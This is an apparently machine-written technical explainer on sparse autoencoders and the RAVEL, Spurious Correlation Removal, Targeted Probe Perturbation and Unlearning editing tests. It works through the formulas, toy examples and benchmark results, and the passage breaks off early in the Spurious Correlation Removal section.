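# Editing tests for sparse autoencoders: RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Unlearning

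## What a sparse autoencoder is and how a model is edited through it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers hope that a latent will match something a person can name, such as a language, a profession or a punctuation mark. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what a neural network computes by examining its parts.

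People, or other language models, can write a plausible description for many latents, but this doesn't show that the latents can be used to change one thing about the model and leave the rest alone. Four tests are meant to measure that. RAVEL changes one fact about an entity, such as the country a city lies in, and checks whether the entity's other facts stay the same. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether gender can be removed from a classifier that should respond only to profession. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) disrupts the detection of one class of text and checks whether the other classes are still detected. Unlearning suppresses a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and checks whether it can still answer questions on unrelated subjects. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined these tests with four measures that involve no editing in *SAEBench*, an evaluation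 suite they ran on more than 200 SAEs.

### Activations, latents and the training loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the state of the computation at each token is a vector called the activation, written $x$ below. It has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and more in larger ones. Most of the SAEs discussed here work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.

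A single coordinate of an activation rarely has just one meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) started from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps somewhat with the others. This works only if few features are active at once, since otherwise the overlaps interfere. An SAE is meant to recover the separate directions from the activations.

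In its basic form it has two parts. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those numbers:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The vector $h$ has one entry per latent, and the number of entries is the SAE's width. If $d_j$ stands for column $j$ of the decoder matrix $W_D$, the reconstruction is

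$$\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_j h_j d_j .$$

Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_j$, which it adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be identical, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should also define it. Karvonen and colleagues initialized them to be equal but let them diverge during training.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

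$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser but less accurate SAE. Researchers usually report L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Gradient-based training cannot minimise a count directly, so the loss uses the sum instead. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few activations. The SAEs in the SAEBench collection have widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, though most work stays between 20 and 200. At the largest width and an L0 of 80, roughly one latent in 800 is active on a given token.

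The reconstruction is never perfect. The part the SAE misses, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error term, and it can be large enough to matter: Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations in their SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions and saw the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rise from 25 to 40. SAEBench puts the same kind of damage on a fixed scale, called loss recovered:

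$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to all zeros. A score of 1 means that replacing the activation with its reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged.

### Why there is no answer key

Cunningham and colleagues supposed that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed vectors $g_1, g_2, \dots$, the network's own features, and sought a dictionary that contains a close match to each. Experimenters can check the result on artificial data, where they chose the $g_j$ themselves, but nobody has a list of the $g_j$ for a real language model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives this as the reason the field depends on proxies.

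A low training loss does not show that an SAE explains a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1 by acting as a lookup table with one latent per activation, which would explain nothing. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy followed a smooth curve, with no bend to suggest where to set it. They cautiously read this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

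Evaluators therefore use concepts that people have named in advance and for which labelled text exists, such as gender, profession and a city's country. The labels give evaluators something to check results against, but labelled concepts are a small sample of what a model represents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests built on these concepts examine only a fraction of an SAE's latents.

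### Three edits

To edit a model through an SAE, one runs the model up to the chosen layer, encodes the activation, changes some entries of $h$, decodes, and replaces the original activation with the result. The four tests use three kinds of edit, which differ in the new value they give to a latent.

Zero ablation sets $h_j$ to 0. An interchange intervention sets $h_j$ to the value of the same latent on another input, so "Paris" might receive some of the latent values of "Tokyo". Negative clamping sets $h_j$ to a fixed negative number, but only on tokens where the latent is active. The ReLU prevents the encoder from producing negative values, so negative clamping always gives the decoder a value outside the range it was trained on.

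If the editor adds the reconstruction error term back after decoding, ablation takes a very simple form. Setting $h_j$ to zero removes one term from the sum, so the edited reconstruction is $\hat{x} - h_j d_j$. Adding $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ gives

$$x' = (\hat{x} - h_j d_j) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - h_j d_j .$$

The reconstruction cancels. To ablate a latent is to subtract its activation times its decoder direction from the original activation, and how well the SAE reconstructs the rest makes no difference to the size or direction of the change. The same cancellation covers any new value $\bar{h}_j$ and any set $F$ of latents, and yields the formula that Cunningham and colleagues used for their own interchange experiments:

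$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{h}_j - h_j)\, d_j$$

For example, suppose the activation is $x = (5.2,\ 3.9,\ 0.3)$ and the SAE has four latents, no decoder bias, and decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $d_4 = (0, 0, 1)$. If the encoder returns $h = (2, 0, 5, 0)$, the reconstruction is $2d_1 + 5d_3 = (5, 4, 0)$ and the error term is $(0.2, -0.1, 0.3)$. Ablating latent 3 leaves a reconstruction of $(2, 0, 0)$, and adding the error back gives $(2.2, -0.1, 0.3)$. Subtracting $5d_3 = (3, 4, 0)$ directly from $x$ gives the same vector.

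If latent 3 has the value 1 on some other input, interchange subtracts only $4d_3$ and gives $(2.8,\ 0.7,\ 0.3)$. Clamping latent 3 to $-25$, the mildest setting in SAEBench's Unlearning test, subtracts $30d_3$ and gives $(-12.8, -20.1, 0.3)$. That vector is more than three times as long as the original and points nearly the opposite way. The scale of a toy example means little, but clamping to a negative value does differ in kind from ablation, because it adds a contribution in the opposite direction as well as removing the latent's original one.

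Ablating a latent can also leave a trace of its concept behind. Before the edit, $x$ has a component of 6.24 along $d_3$. Afterwards 1.24 remains, almost all of it from latent 1, whose direction overlaps with that of latent 3. A classifier that uses the component along $d_3$ would still detect this trace, even though latent 3 is at zero.

SCR and TPP add the error term back to confine the change to the chosen latents. Karvonen and colleagues left it out of RAVEL after finding that including it lowered the scores, often by about 0.02 on the overall score. A RAVEL edit therefore changes the chosen latents and also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example, the interchange would produce $(2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$.

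### Probes and descriptions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Given biographies labelled "nurse" or "professor", logistic regression finds a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$, and the probe predicts "nurse" whenever $w \cdot x + c$ is positive. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to read from the activation, but not that the model uses it. Removing latent $j$ subtracts $h_j\,d_j$ from the activation, so it changes $w \cdot x + c$ by exactly $-h_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$. A latent therefore affects the probe more when it is strongly active and $d_j$ is closely aligned with $w$.

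Sparse probing tests whether a classifier can work from only a handful of latents. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession in a biography. For each task, it averages every latent's activity over the tokens of a text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, with $k$ at 1, 2 or 5. It then trains a probe on those latents alone and reports accuracy on held-out texts. A high score at $k = 1$ means that one latent is almost enough to classify the texts. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, SAEs clearly beat the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw coordinates of the residual stream, but different SAEs had similar scores.

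The automated interpretability score can be computed without choosing a concept in advance. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, GPT-4 wrote a description of a latent based on five text fragments on which it was highly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on each token of ten further fragments. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activity. One latent, described as active on the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, with the vague description "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

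In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argued for a task that is easier and takes less compute. They reasoned that because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, a description should above all separate the passages where it is active from those where it is not. To compute their detection score, they ask a judge model to answer yes or no, for each whole passage, whether the latent is active there.

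SAEBench follows this design, with GPT-4o mini as both writer and judge and a sample of 1,000 latents per SAE. The writer sees the sequences on which the latent is most active, plus others drawn with probability proportional to its activity, all with the activating tokens marked. The judge gets the description and a shuffled set of 14 unmarked sequences: 10 random ones, 2 on which the latent reaches its maximum, and 2 more drawn in proportion to activity. It predicts which of them activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions. If the latent is inactive on all 10 random sequences, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on 10 of 14, or 71%, without using the description.

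This procedure does not use the decoder, since the description, the test sequences and the correct answers all come from $h$. Sparse probing does not use the decoder either, so Chanin classes both as encoder-only. The description covers when a latent is active, but the effect of editing the latent depends on the direction $d_j$ and on what the later layers do with it.

The text that activates a latent sometimes matches the latent's effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes, and when they ablated it, the prediction that fell most was the "s" after the apostrophe in "let's". In other cases the two don't match. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in the larger model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was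 only 0.6. Someone who judged this latent by its description would overlook it despite its clear effect. The opposite mismatch is a bigger problem for editing. A latent can have an accurate description, yet removing it changes little because later layers don't use its direction or because other latents carry the same information.

### Splitting and absorption

Other latents often do carry the same information, for two known reasons. The first is feature splitting, in which a wider SAE may divide among several latents what a narrow one represents with a single latent, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This is harmless for someone interpreting the latents, but an editor who wants to remove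 "starts with L" has to find both. The second reason is feature absorption, which is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to track "starts with S" and found it inactive on the word "short". A different latent, specific to "short", was active there and also supplied the "starts with S" direction. Ablating that latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but the effect vanished if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction. Absorption results from the sparsity penalty. Every "short" starts with S, so a single latent that writes both directions incurs a smaller penalty than two latents that write one each. In a toy model with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only in the presence of another.

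Because of absorption, an edit can remove too little or too much. Ablating the "starts with S" latent leaves the concept intact on "short", and ablating the "short" latent removes the first letter along with the word. SCR and TPP therefore ablate sets of latents instead of single ones. In the SAEBench paper, the set size (Top-N) ranges from 5 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues also defend zero ablation as a more demanding edit than making large changes to a few important latents. Such changes can alter a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many latents, whereas zero ablation removes a concept completely only if the set includes all the latents that carry it.

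The four tests combine these pieces in different ways. The last column matters most for interpreting a score, because a change in a probe's accuracy is evidence about the edited activation but doesn't by itself show what the model would write.

| Test | Edit | How the latents are chosen | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Interchange of latent values between two entities, at the entity's last token | A trained on/off mask over the latents, rewarded for changing the target fact and keeping the others | The model's own completions |
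| SCR | Zero ablation of the Top-N latents | Largest contribution, positive or negative, to a probe for the unwanted concept, such as gender | Accuracy of a biased probe for the wanted concept, such as profession, on balanced data |
| TPP | Zero ablation of the Top-N latents | Largest positive contribution to a probe for the target class | Accuracy of the probes for the target class and for every other class |
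| Unlearning | Negative clamping wherever a chosen latent is active | Often active on biology text, rarely active on general text from Wikipedia | The model's answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and on unrelated subjects |

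## RAVEL: changing one fact about a city and keeping the others

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, applies interchange interventions to facts that a model can already recall. If an edit successfully copies Tokyo's country to Paris, the model places Paris in Japan but answers every other question about Paris as before. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed the test to compare many interpretability methods, including SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues later adapted it to compare SAEs with each other.

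### The dataset

The dataset covers five types of entity. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, timezone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
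| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, color, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. A city's timezone makes its country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but both are numbers, so they have the same possible answers.

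RAVEL uses two kinds of prompt. An attribute prompt mentions an entity and stops where one of its attributes should come next, as in "Paris is in the continent of". An entity prompt mentions an entity without leaving an attribute to fill in, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The entity prompts come from Wikipedia.

The dataset also has two fixed splits into training, development and test sets. The Entity split uses new entities for testing but keeps the templates from training, and the Context split does the reverse. The choice matters because a method can memorize entities. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. The probe for a laureate's birth year was right 100% of the time on the Context split and 1% of the time on the Entity split. For a city's continent, the figures were 100% and 96%, so what that probe learned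 carried over to new cities.

An edit can only change a fact the model has learned, so for each model the experimenter keeps the entities and templates on which the model answers most accurately. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, including 800 cities, with an average accuracy of 94 to 97% depending on the entity type.

### Moving Paris to Japan

In one trial with an SAE, the experimenter runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", takes the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in a chosen layer, and encodes it. The experimenter then runs the model on "Paris is in the country of" up to the same layer and encodes the activation at the last token of "Paris". For a subset of the latents, the country set $F$, the experimenter overwrites the Paris values with the Tokyo values, decodes the result, replaces the original activation with it, and runs the remaining layers. If the next word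 is "Japan", the edit has changed the country. The experimenter then makes the same swap under "People in Paris speak", where the right answer is still "French", and under "Paris is in the continent of", where it is still "Europe".

The swap happens at the last token of the city's name because the model has processed the whole name by then and has probably gathered its information about the city there. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" into multiple tokens, so the swap happens at the last one, "is". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers, in which case a swap at one place will miss part of it.

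RAVEL uses interchange rather than other edits because most conceivable edits set activations to values that no input would produce. In an interchange, each feature takes a value that it has on some input. The combination of values can still be unusual, since few texts would combine Tokyo's country with Paris's language.

Three formulas turn the trials into a score. Write $A_E$ for the correct value of attribute $A$ for entity $E$, and $\mathrm{II}_F(p, q)$ for the model's answer to prompt $p$ after the features in $F$ have taken their values from prompt $q$. Let $p_A$ be a prompt that calls for attribute $A$ of the base entity $E$ (Paris), and let $q$ mention the source entity $E'$ (Tokyo). Cause is the share of trials in which the target attribute takes on the source's value:

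$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}_F(p_A, q) = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

Isolation is the share of trials in which another attribute $B$ keeps its own value, averaged over all the attributes in the set $\mathcal{A}$ except the target:

$$\mathrm{Isolation}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}_F(p_B, q) = B_E\,\big]$$

Disentangle is their mean:

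$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Isolation})$$

RAVEL uses each attribute in turn as the target, with its own set $F$, and averages the scores over the targets to get the score for an entity type. The table shows how the score is calculated for three edits with country as the target.

| | No change | Perfect country edit | Everything swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the country of" | France | Japan | Japan |
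| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |
| Cause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isolation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disentangle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and so does an edit that replaces every fact about Paris with the corresponding fact about Tokyo. The useful range of the score therefore starts at about 0.5.

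### The first comparison, on Llama2-7B

Each method in the original comparison has a set of features and a way to choose the ones that belong to an attribute. For principal component analysis (PCA), the features are the directions along which activations vary most. For the SAE, they are its 16,384 latents, trained on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type. For both methods, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features and put the features with large weights into $F$. They also tested an adversarial probe, which looks for a few directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute.

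The remaining methods learn from the swaps themselves. Differential binary masking works on neurons, meaning the single coordinates of the activation, and learns which of them to swap. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns new directions. It keeps $k$ perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of a matrix $W$ and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$x' = x + W^\top W\,(x_{\text{source}} - x)$$

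Training adjusts $W$ until the model answers with the source's value for the target attribute. That objective rewards Cause and ignores Isolation. In Multi-task DAS, Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss for every other attribute that the edit should leave alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B)$$

Each term is a cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Masking was extended in the same way.

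A two-number example shows why it helps to learn directions. Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$ for Paris and $(1, 5)$ for Tokyo, and later layers read the country from the sum of the two numbers and the continent from the first minus the second. Paris has a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, while Tokyo has 6 and −4. To move Paris to Japan and keep it in Europe, the edited activation must have a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which makes it $(4, 2)$. Swapping in Tokyo's value for the first neuron gives $(1, 1)$, and doing so for the second gives $(3, 5)$. Both get the sum and the difference wrong. DAS can learn the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a swap along it adds $(1, 1)$ to the Paris vector, giving $(4, 2)$. An SAE would allow the same edit if its latents happened to lie along the right directions.

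The scores below are averages over all five entity types.

| Method | What its features were trained on | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation swapped | Nothing | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| PCA | Activations only | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| SAE | Activations only | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| Mask over neurons | Swaps | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| Multi-task mask over neurons | Swaps | 0.537 | 0.539 |
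| DAS | Swaps | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| Multi-task DAS | Swaps | 0.601 | 0.656 |

The SAE beat PCA and came close to the probe on new entities, but an edit that changed nothing would have scored about as well. On new cities, the reason differed between attributes. When the target was language, the SAE edit had a Cause of 0.050 and an Isolation of 0.918, so it rarely changed the other answers but rarely changed the language either. When the target was country, it had a Cause of 0.700 and an Isolation of 0.404, so it usually changed the country but also disturbed more than half of the other answers. Multi-task DAS had a Cause of 0.656 and an Isolation of 0.827 for country.

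Swapping the whole activation scored about 0.40 instead of the expected 0.5, probably because the source's last token did not always carry enough information for the model to adopt the new value. Cause is then below 1, while the swap still destroys the base entity's other attributes. PCA usually did best when it swapped the largest number of components, and its result for new verbs shows the same pattern, with a Cause of 0.786 and an Isolation of 0.040.

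These figures are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about SAEs. They describe one early design with a small training set, whereas each SAE in the SAEBench collection was trained on 500 million tokens. Huang and colleagues also used a weak method to choose latents, ranking them by classifier weights. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways of predicting how ablating a single latent changes a model's output. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17 to 35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, while predictions from the gradient of the output had the right sign in 91 to 97%. Sets of latents chosen by the gradient method also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by probe coefficients. The low score may therefore partly reflect a poor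 choice of latents from a dictionary that was better than the score suggests.

### A learned mask, and neurons as the rival

Experimenters can avoid that problem by learning the choice of latents from swaps as well. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this for four public SAEs. Their mask has one trainable number $m_j$ per latent, and during training the edited latent is a mixture of its two values:

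$$h_j^{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \sigma(m_j/T)\big)\,h_j^{\text{base}} + \sigma(m_j/T)\,h_j^{\text{source}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The temperature $T$ starts high, so the weights vary smoothly and gradient descent can adjust them. As $T$ falls, each weight moves towards 0 (keep the base value) or 1 (take the source value), so the final weights are close to a list of latents to swap.

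GPT-2 small is a weak model, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five examples in every prompt and kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model predicted correctly. They trained masks to change the country and keep the continent, or the reverse. They compared the SAEs with a mask over ordinary neurons, as a baseline, and with DAS, as a "skyline" for what a supervised method can reach.

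In layers 1 and 5, DAS scored 0.94 to 0.96 and neurons scored 0.71 to 0.73. The best SAE, from OpenAI, scored 0.73 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, about the same as the neurons. The other three SAEs scored below the neurons in every layer tested. For example, an SAE trained by Joseph Bloom scored 0.43 and 0.45 on the two edits in layer 1.

Part of Bloom's low result comes from poor reconstruction. Chaudhary and Geiger ran the model on the SAEs' reconstructions without any swap. In layer 1, the model answered 95% of the prompts correctly with OpenAI's SAE, but only 56% of the country prompts and 47% of the continent prompts with Bloom's. If the reconstruction has already lost a fact, no choice of latents can preserve it. But the result for an SAE from Apollo Research is hard to explain this way. The model answered almost no prompts correctly with its layer 1 reconstructions, yet the SAE scored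 0.59 and 0.57 once the mask was applied.

The comparison with neurons shows how well a trained mask can perform even with features that are not expected to be interpretable. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison in *MIB*, a broader benchmark of interpretability methods. They used two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, with the large public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They tested three city attributes. Half the trials called for a change and half for none, which gives Cause and Isolation equal weight. They tried the swap at the city's last token and at the prompt's last token. The table shows each method's best score in any layer.

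| Features swapped | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Masked neurons | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Masked SAE latents | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Masked PCA components | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
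| Whole activation | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

In six comparisons with neurons, SAE latents won two, both on Gemma-2 attributes and by one point, and lost four. When scores were averaged over layers, they lost all six. For country in Gemma-2 and language in Llama-3.1, the best SAE edit did no better than swapping the whole activation. For continent, SAEs beat the whole-activation swap by 0.10 in both models.

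Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are generally no better than neurons as a unit of analysis. They did not tune any method exhaustively, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gap between DAS and the SAEs is far larger and appears for every attribute in both models.

### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues keep the learned mask. They test two of the five entity types, cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They run the model on all the prompts and select the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy. For each SAE, they then train a multi-task mask over the latents on 7,000 examples. Half of these reward changing the target attribute, and half reward keeping another attribute. They train for two epochs, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.0001, and compute the score on a separate set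 of 3,000 examples.

The edit is applied to the entity's last token, as in the original. It leaves out the reconstruction error term, so an SAE that reconstructs poorly scores lower even if its latents are well separated. RAVEL is the slowest test in the suite, at about 45 minutes per SAE, partly because the language model has to generate answers. SCR and TPP need only stored activations and take a few minutes each.

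The mask is trained on the correct answers, so a high score shows that some subset of the latents can carry out the edit and that gradient descent can find it given thousands of labelled swaps. The test never uses descriptions of the latents, so it doesn't measure whether a person could pick out the same latents by reading them.

The mask cannot correct flaws in the dictionary, however, because it can only select or exclude whole latents. Suppose an SAE had one latent for places in France, one for places in Japan, and others for the continents and languages. The country mask would select the latents for France, Japan and every other country in the data, because the same mask is used for all cities. In a swap between Paris and Tokyo, most of these latents would make no difference, because they are inactive on both cities and the swap would replace a zero with a zero. At an L0 of 80, at most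 about 160 latents can affect a given swap.

Absorption causes the same problem for a swap as for an ablation. If a latent specific to "Paris" also supplies the "in France" direction, swapping that latent disturbs whatever else it carries, while leaving it out of the mask leaves some of the country information in place. Training the mask better will not help, because this part of the result depends on the SAE itself.

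Karvonen and colleagues trained Multi-task DAS and a multi-task mask together to see what an edit could achieve without this restriction. The combined method could rotate the activation freely before choosing what to swap, and it scored 0.87. They trained it for ten passes instead of two because it has many more parameters, and judged by eye when it had converged.

### Reading a score of 0.706

A rearrangement of the Disentangle formula makes its scores easier to interpret:

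$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,\mathrm{Cause} - (1 - \mathrm{Isolation})\,\big]$$

The term $1 - \mathrm{Isolation}$ is the share of trials in which an attribute that should have stayed the same changed. The score exceeds 0.5 only if the edit changes the target attribute more often than it changes the others, and the excess is half the difference between those two rates.

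For a widely used Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin reports a Disentangle score of 0.706 and a Cause of 0.676, both averaged over five runs. Isolation must then be 0.736. The edit changed the target attribute as intended in about 68% of trials and disturbed another attribute in about 26%. The difference is 0.41, against 0.74 for the skyline. On a scale from the 0.5 floor to the 0.87 skyline, this SAE is 56% of the way up:

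$$\frac{0.706 - 0.5}{0.87 - 0.5} \approx 0.56$$

Methods with similar scores can behave very differently. In layer 1 of GPT-2 small, the neuron mask that Chaudhary and Geiger trained for countries scored 0.71, almost the same as this SAE. The mask changed the country in 96% of trials but kept the continent in only 46%. Someone who needs side effects to be rare would learn more from separate Cause and Isolation scores than from their mean.

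The floor of 0.5 is only approximate. Two cities are often on the same continent, so the source and base have the same answer. An edit that does nothing then gets credit under Cause, and one that swaps everything gets credit under Isolation. If a share $s$ of the pairs agree on every attribute's value, either edit scores $(1 + s)/2$ instead of 0.5. Chaudhary and Geiger used 1,600 swaps per target, which is the number of ordered pairs of 40 cities when each city is also paired with itself, so their data probably include many pairs with shared values. Shared values would also help explain why the whole-activation swap in MIB reached 0.62 for continents, of which RAVEL has six, but no more than 0.57 for countries and languages. If they raised SAEBench's floor to 0.55, the SAE that scored 0.706 would be just under halfway from the floor to the skyline.

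An error in the other direction is also possible. Without the error term, an SAE edit that swaps no latents still replaces the activation with its reconstruction, which can make some of the model's correct answers wrong. An SAE that reconstructs badly can therefore score below 0.5, as Bloom's did.

### Facts that the model itself may not keep apart

A low score may result from how the model computes facts rather than from a flaw in the SAE. If a model's later layers computed a city's continent from its country, then changing only Paris's country to Japan would also change the model's answer for its continent to "Asia". RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, even though the SAE had located the country exactly.

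Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may be inseparable in a given model, in which case no feature could score 1 on both Cause and Isolation. They argue that we would still learn something from this result about how the model organizes its knowledge. They add that the benchmark can still rank methods because all of them are tested on the same model, and the method that separates the attributes more is better, provided that it is faithful to how the model works.

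The RAVEL paper's own results partly support the objection. In Llama2-7B, country and language were hard to separate, and so were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. Those two hard pairs caused trouble for all five supervised methods, even though their training objectives differed, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model.

However, some apparent entanglement disappeared with a better objective. When plain DAS edited any attribute of a city, the continent and timezone tended to change as well. Multi-task DAS largely prevented this. For new cities, it raised average Isolation from 0.513 to 0.898, while average Cause fell from 0.730 to 0.571. Isolation also varied by layer, rising for the country feature from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. If one method fails to separate two attributes in one layer, that is therefore weak evidence that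 the model cannot separate them.

Chaudhary and Geiger used DAS to change a city's country in layer 1 of GPT-2 small. The country changed correctly in 94% of trials, and the continent stayed the same in 93%. The two facts occupy separate directions in that layer, so the logical link between them can't explain why the best SAE scored only 0.73. The same 40 cities appear in both the training and test pairs, so the result doesn't show how well the DAS directions would work on other cities. The cities were reused to give the SAEs their best chance.

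The evidence from larger models is less clear. In MIB, the best DAS score for the country in Gemma-2 was 0.67, compared with the 0.87 that Karvonen and colleagues report for their skyline. The figures do not contradict each other, because the two benchmarks differ in their attributes, prompts and training. But they show that a skyline depends on the effort put into raising it, so it is a lower rather than an upper limit on how far the attributes can be separated.

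If the skyline of 0.87 applies to the same model and layer, it splits the shortfall of the SAE that scored 0.706 into two parts. Inseparable facts can't explain the 0.16 between the SAE and the skyline, because another edit of the same activations separated the facts to that degree. The remaining 0.13, between the skyline and a perfect score, may come from the model or from too little training of the skyline.

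## Spurious Correlation Removal: taking gender out of a profession classifier

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) evaluates a separate classifier, whereas RAVEL evaluates the language model's own answers. The experimenter trains this classifier on the model's activations to tell one profession from another. In the training data, gender and profession always go together, so the classifier learns to rely on both. The test measures how much the experimenter can reduce the classifier's reliance on gender by setting a few latents to zero.

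### SHIFT, the repair by hand

SCR automates SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that Marks and colleagues carried out by hand. They drew two sets from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contained equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

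A linear classifier was trained on activations from Pythia-70M, using only the ambiguous set. Those labels don't show whether the task is to recognise nurses or women. Most methods for removing an unwanted signal need some labelled examples in which it doesn't coincide with the intended one. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such examples are available.

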